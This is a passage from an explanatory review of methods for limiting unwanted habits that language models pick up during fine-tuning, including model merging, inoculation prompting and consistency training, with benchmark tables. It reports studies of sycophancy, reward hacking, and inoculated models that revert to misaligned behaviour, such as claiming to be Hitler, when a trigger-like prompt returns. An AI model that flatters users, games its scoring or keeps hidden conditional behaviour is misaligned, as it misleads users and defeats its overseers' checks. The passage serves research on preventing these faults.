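| Distance from the parent | Equal KL divergence on the new task means equal forgetting, whatever the data or method | Strong support in a small network, weaker support in language models, and some exceptions |

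Bias and distance from the parent model are the hardest explanations to separate, because learning any new habit also changes the model's answers. Researchers could write two versions of the same training responses, one in a single unusual style and the other in varied styles that are just as improbable for the parent. They could then train a model on each version until both had the same KL divergence from the parent, and repeat this at two learning rates. If general ability fell equally, distance would be enough to explain the decline. If it fell further with the uniform style, the shared bias would be causing additional harm.

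## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to limit the damage from fine-tuning before its cause is known. Some remedies limit everything a model learns from a dataset, while others target an unwanted behavior the developer has already noticed. Both kinds can also weaken the skill the developer wanted the model to learn.

### Splitting the data and averaging the models

Fu and colleagues reasoned that models trained on different data would pick up different biases, which might disappear if the models were combined. Their method, disperse-then-merge, has three steps:

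1. Split TÜLU-V2-mix at random into four parts of about 81,500 examples each.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each part.
3. Average the four copies, weight by weight, into a single model.

If a weight is 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20 in the four copies, its value in the merged model is their average, 0.14. The idea came from *Fuse to Forget* (2023), which found that merging models kept the knowledge they had in common and lost the rest, including shortcuts and memorised text.

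Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually ruins both, because the same weight does a different job in each. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from one parent tend to stay in the same region of low loss, so their average usually works too. They give a limit on the damage from averaging two such models:

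loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling d quadruples the limit.

The merged model beat ordinary SFT on all nine benchmarks. It also beat SFT on MT-bench and Vicuna-bench, two tests of open-ended instruction-following in which a language model grades the answers out of 10. The table includes two of the alternatives Fu and colleagues tried: an L2 penalty, which discourages large weight changes, and Uniform Soup, which averages several models, each trained on the whole dataset with different settings.

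| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 18.50 | 49.74 | 42.78 | 17.68 | 4.86 | 6.26 |
| L2 penalty | 18.27 | 49.98 | 43.61 | 16.46 | 4.61 | 6.39 |
| Uniform Soup | 19.03 | 50.24 | 42.92 | 14.02 | 5.04 | 7.48 |
| Disperse-then-merge | 20.62 | 50.43 | 44.46 | 18.29 | 5.19 | 6.60 |

Compared with ordinary SFT, the method produced 28 more correct answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K, about 100 more out of 14,000 on MMLU and one more out of 164 on HumanEval. Some of these gains could be due to chance, but the method also helped other base models. Mistral-7b scored 43.5% on GSM8K, compared with 38.5% after ordinary SFT, and Baichuan-2-7b regained 1.7 of the 2.2 points it had lost on MMLU. The method worked less well when the dataset being split was small. With LIMA's 1,000 examples, the MMLU score was 0.45 points lower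 than with ordinary SFT.

Disperse-then-merge takes almost no extra compute because its four training runs together process the same examples as one ordinary run. Uniform Soup requires a full training run for each model it averages.

### What averaging removes

Disperse-then-merge may have improved scores without removing dataset biases. Uniform Soup, which merges models trained on the same examples, gained 0.50 points on MMLU, most of disperse-then-merge's 0.69, although it helped much less on GSM8K. Fu and colleagues suggest that Uniform Soup's models shared more biases because they had trained on the same data. But each of them also trained for about four times as long as a model that saw only a quarter of the data, and scores had declined late in training, so the longer training may also explain the smaller gains. A fairer comparison would include one model trained on a single quarter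 of the data.

Fu and colleagues tried six ways of grouping similar examples by their instructions, responses or both. These scored between 49.4% and 50.0% on MMLU, slightly below the random split. If the method worked by giving each copy its own biases, grouping should have helped, because each group would have different biases. But grouping also separates skills. If one copy gets most of the mathematics examples, averaging the copies dilutes what it learned, which may be why the grouped versions scored only 14.9% to 19.7% on GSM8K.

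Averaging the four models' predictions, with their weights left separate, scored 50.39% on MMLU, almost the same as the merged model's 50.43%. This fits a simpler explanation, that averaging cancels errors the models make independently. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) analyses merged models with a standard decomposition, which for four models is roughly:

expected error = bias² + variance/4 + (3/4) × covariance

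In this formula, bias is how far the models' average prediction is from the truth, variance is how much individual predictions differ, and covariance is how much the models' errors vary together. Suppose bias² is 0.04, variance is 0.08 and covariance is 0.02. One model then has an expected error of 0.12, and the average of four has 0.075. If all four always made the same errors, covariance would equal variance and averaging would leave the error at 0.12. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* found that training the separate models for too long raised both variance and covariance, and that simple averaging then gave worse results.

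In the invented customer-service dataset, merging would preserve the link between formality and refunds but mostly remove a memorized courier reference. A random quarter of the 900 training exchanges contains about 45 refund requests, all formal, so each copy learns that a formal message means a refund. If every copy raises the probability of "Refund" from 0.01 to 0.5, the merged model does too. The courier reference 48213 appears in only one quarter. Suppose the copy trained on that quarter raises the number's logit by 4, which takes its probability from 0.01 to 0.36. If averaging the four copies' weights roughly averages their logits, the merged model raises that logit by only 1, and the probability is 0.03.

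The same explanation fits the merged model's answers on MMLU. The model was nearly always right when all four copies were right, and usually right when only one was wrong. Fu and colleagues attribute the second result to the loss of biases unique to one copy, but three copies that give the right answer will usually outvote the fourth, whatever caused its mistake.

Developers of a mixed dataset could instead split it by source. *Fuse to Forget* points out that data from different sources have different biases, so a habit found only in ShareGPT would then affect only one copy of the model. To test this, researchers could plant a harmless phrase in one source and compare how often it survives merging when the data are split by source and when they are split at random.

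### Staying close to the parent

Other general remedies limit how far fine-tuning moves the model. An L2 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared distance from the parent's weights. LoRA restricts the form of the change. A developer can also fine-tune as usual and then average the result with its parent:

merged weights = (1 − α) × parent's weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The merged model keeps half of every change when α = 0.5. Lin and colleagues compared these methods on MedCalc, the set of medical calculations. The table gives average percentages for three models at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. FLOW weights easy and hard examples differently.

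| Method | MedCalc, higher rate | General ability, higher rate | MedCalc, lower rate | General ability, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 55.8 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| L2 penalty | 55.5 | 39.5 | 50.6 | 69.7 |
| LoRA | 26.6 | 48.3 | 18.1 | 49.0 |
| Averaging with the parent | 40.1 | 64.4 | 19.8 | 72.7 |
| FLOW | 55.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 69.2 |

At the higher rate, averaging with the parent preserved 26 points of general ability but lowered the MedCalc score by 16 points. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate did better than this on both measures for all three models. The L2 penalty changed little at the higher rate. At the lower rate, it raised general ability by half a point but lowered the MedCalc score by 2.8 points.

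LoRA looks worst, but both learning rates are probably too low for it. Its average general score also includes 12.4% for Gemma3-4B at both rates, far below the other two models' scores. Without Gemma, the average at the higher rate is 66%, but the other two models still show a large loss on MedCalc, where they averaged 21%.

None of these methods distinguishes a bias from a skill. If a model has learned to calculate clinical scores and also to answer everything like a medical worksheet, halving every weight change from fine-tuning weakens both.

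### When does merging with the parent help?

Results from 2025 and 2026 differ on how well merging a tuned model with its parent works. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports some of the best. The researchers merged the official base and instruction-tuned versions of several models and measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers but only 40% are correct, the calibration error for that set is 0.5.

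Instruction tuning had made the models badly overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B's calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53 and its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. At both 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, the best merge of the base and tuned models was more than four points more accurate than the tuned model. Both base models had outscored their tuned versions, so part of this gain was accuracy that tuning had lost. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B merge that gave 70% of the weight to the tuned version scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one.

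As the merged model moved closer to the base model, it followed instructions less well and produced more toxic output. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the safety of any merged model before using it.

Merging helped other models less. *CapTrack* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on legal data and merged the result with the original model in several ways. Every method lost some of the new learning in preserving older abilities, and the paper concludes that merging is unlikely to avoid this trade-off. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), merging in even a little of the base model lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores and severely lowered OpenThinker3-7B's. The paper suggests that these models had moved unusually far from their base models, which fits the limit that Song and Zheng describe.

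*CFA* (2026) took a small vision-language model trained on navigation with reinforcement learning and tested nine averages of it and its parent. It judged them all inferior to its own method, which anchors the model's internal representations during training. Merging a fine-tuned model with its parent therefore seems most useful when fine-tuning has changed the model only moderately. Merging needs no further training, so a developer can try it in minutes, but it won't remove a bias that the parent already had.

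### Asking for the unwanted habit during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from learning an unwanted habit by adding an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for that habit. The developer leaves the training responses unchanged and drops the instruction when people use the model. Two groups discovered that they were working on this idea and published it in October 2025 under the same main title.

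In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the resulting model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

The gradient helps explain this. Without the instruction, the model might give the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, and the gradient on that word's logit would have a magnitude of 0.99. With the instruction, the probability might already be 0.9 and the magnitude only 0.1. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

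A further experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a smaller model to associate "Alice" with writing in capitals and "Bob" with writing in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. Adding an extra prompt was therefore not enough, and the model had to have learned which behaviour the prompt referred to.

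Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the effect with a simple equation:

change in the habit = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already produces)

The change is measured without the instruction, and k is the share of the training effect that carries over without it. In a small test of the theory, k was usually close to 1. Suppose k is 1 and the training responses score 90 out of 100 for flattery. A model that scores 10 under an ordinary prompt would change by 80 points, while one that an inoculation prompt has already raised to 80 would change by only 10.

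The same equation predicts when the method will block something useful. Asking for brevity during training let a model learn playfulness without becoming brief. But asking for playfulness also stopped a model from learning empathy, because the playful answers were already more empathetic.

### Inoculating against a spurious correlation

Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on a shortcut of the kind found in early classifiers. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed the correlation, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would do badly.

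Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse. In this experiment, the more an instruction made the original model rely on ambiance, the better it worked as an inoculation (correlation 0.90), so a developer can compare instructions before training. This comparison was less reliable in three other experiments, where the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

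To use inoculation prompting, the developer has to know the unwanted habit in advance and find the right words for it. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on arithmetic questions in which the user always proposed the right answer, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this much more than the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the arithmetic test to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely gave a real correction.

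Inoculation had mixed effects on general ability. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated data that didn't contain the unwanted behavior, IFEval scores stayed the same for a model trained on code but fell for one trained on Reddit replies.

### The habit can return

An inoculated model may retain the unwanted behaviour and show it when a prompt resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data that could lead models to identify themselves as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer as a well-known person from the twentieth century might have. The trained models never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when the researchers restored the instruction. Close paraphrases of it also brought the behaviour back.

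Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may also come from training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that a model can tie everything it learns to such a prompt and then, without it, show less of both the unwanted behavior and the skills the developer wanted. Rewording the instruction from example to example reduced this problem.

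A more selective version inoculates only some of the examples. Tan and colleagues used a dataset with half its answers in Spanish and half in French. They added the instruction only to the Spanish half, and the model reliably learned to answer in French. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026) studied a harder case, in which 95% of the examples had both the wanted and the unwanted trait. They repeated the clean 5% until it made up a quarter of training, paired it with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and inoculated the rest.

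Across six combinations of models and traits, this method left less of the unwanted trait than ordinary inoculation did and, on average, more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples helped even when they made up only 1% of the data. Putting contaminated examples in the clean group substantially increased the unwanted trait, while leaving clean examples in the inoculated group did little harm. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure whether an example is clean.

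This version needs some examples that show the skill without the habit. The invented customer-service dataset has none, so the developer would have to write them first.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, usually without human labels. It may help remove a shortcut, since a model that treats formal and casual messages alike can't use tone to detect refunds, but it doesn't ensure that the model's answers are correct.

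In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (June 2026), Africa and Mani tested seven methods on models with deliberately induced faults. One fault was a habit of agreeing with users, learned from arithmetic data in which the user was always right. Like the formality rule, this bias held in every example in the dataset. Consistency training reduced the habit in only 25% of 174 runs.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it answered the same prompt without the cue. This works if the original answer is good, but if the model already flatters users without the cue, BCT trains it to keep doing so. BCT raised agreement with wrong users by an average of 10 percentage points, and a related method that matches the model's internal activations raised it by 19 points.

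The results were different for a spurious correlation, the ambiance shortcut in the restaurant reviews. In Africa and Mani's tests, the five methods that generate new training answers reduced the fault in half of 173 runs, as expected by chance. BCT reduced it by an average of 13 points and the activation method increased it by 9.5, but neither effect was reliable across 20 runs. The evidence of entrenchment therefore applies to sycophancy, not to every learned shortcut.

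Consistency training did suppress reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many unstable forms, while sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is a single stable strategy that survives changes in the prompt. Among Llama models, consistency training methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base versions but barely changed it in instruction-tuned ones.

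BCT can also complement inoculation. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, used it to make inoculated models behave the same with and without the old instruction, and found that it reduced the remaining misalignment. The target answers came from a model that already behaved better without the instruction, so training for consistency encouraged the better behaviour.

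### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends mostly on whether the developer knows what the bias is. The table also covers data balancing, token reweighting, and the two methods that work on the weight change, GRASP (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) and the truncation method of Sun and Troitskii.

| Remedy | What the developer must know about the bias | Main cost | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
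| Disperse-then-merge | Nothing | Almost no extra computing, but may not help with small datasets | Memorised details and habits confined to one part of the data |
| Averaging with the parent | Nothing | Part of the new skill, and some safety training if the parent is a base model | Any habit the parent lacked, weakened along with the skill |
| L2 penalty | Nothing | Little or some of the new skill, for a small benefit | Any large change to the weights |
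| LoRA | Nothing | Much of the new skill at the learning rates tested on MedCalc | Mainly memorised details |
| Lower learning rate | Nothing | Slower learning, and sometimes a worse result on the new task | General damage from large updates |
| Training on the model's own new answers | Nothing, but needs a way to check answers | Computing to generate answers throughout training | Habits that come from other writers' responses |
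| Token reweighting | Nothing | Slower learning of unfamiliar formats and facts | Damage from hard-to-predict tokens |
| Data balancing | The habit and the examples that teach it | New or rewritten examples | A known dataset-wide bias |
| GRASP | Nothing in advance, but someone should inspect what it blocks | A second fine-tuning run | A trait shared by nearly all examples in a varied task |
| Truncating the weight change | Nothing in principle, but a balanced test set helps to choose the setting | Up to two points of accuracy in the published tests | Shortcuts in classification |
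| Inoculation prompting | How to describe the habit in words | The habit can return under similar prompts, and wanted traits can weaken | A known dataset-wide bias |
| Selective inoculation | The same, plus which examples are clean | Sorting the examples | A known bias that is absent from at least a few examples |
| Consistency training | For BCT and the activation method, which cues trigger the habit | Can strengthen a stable habit such as sycophancy | Habits that change with the wording of the prompt |
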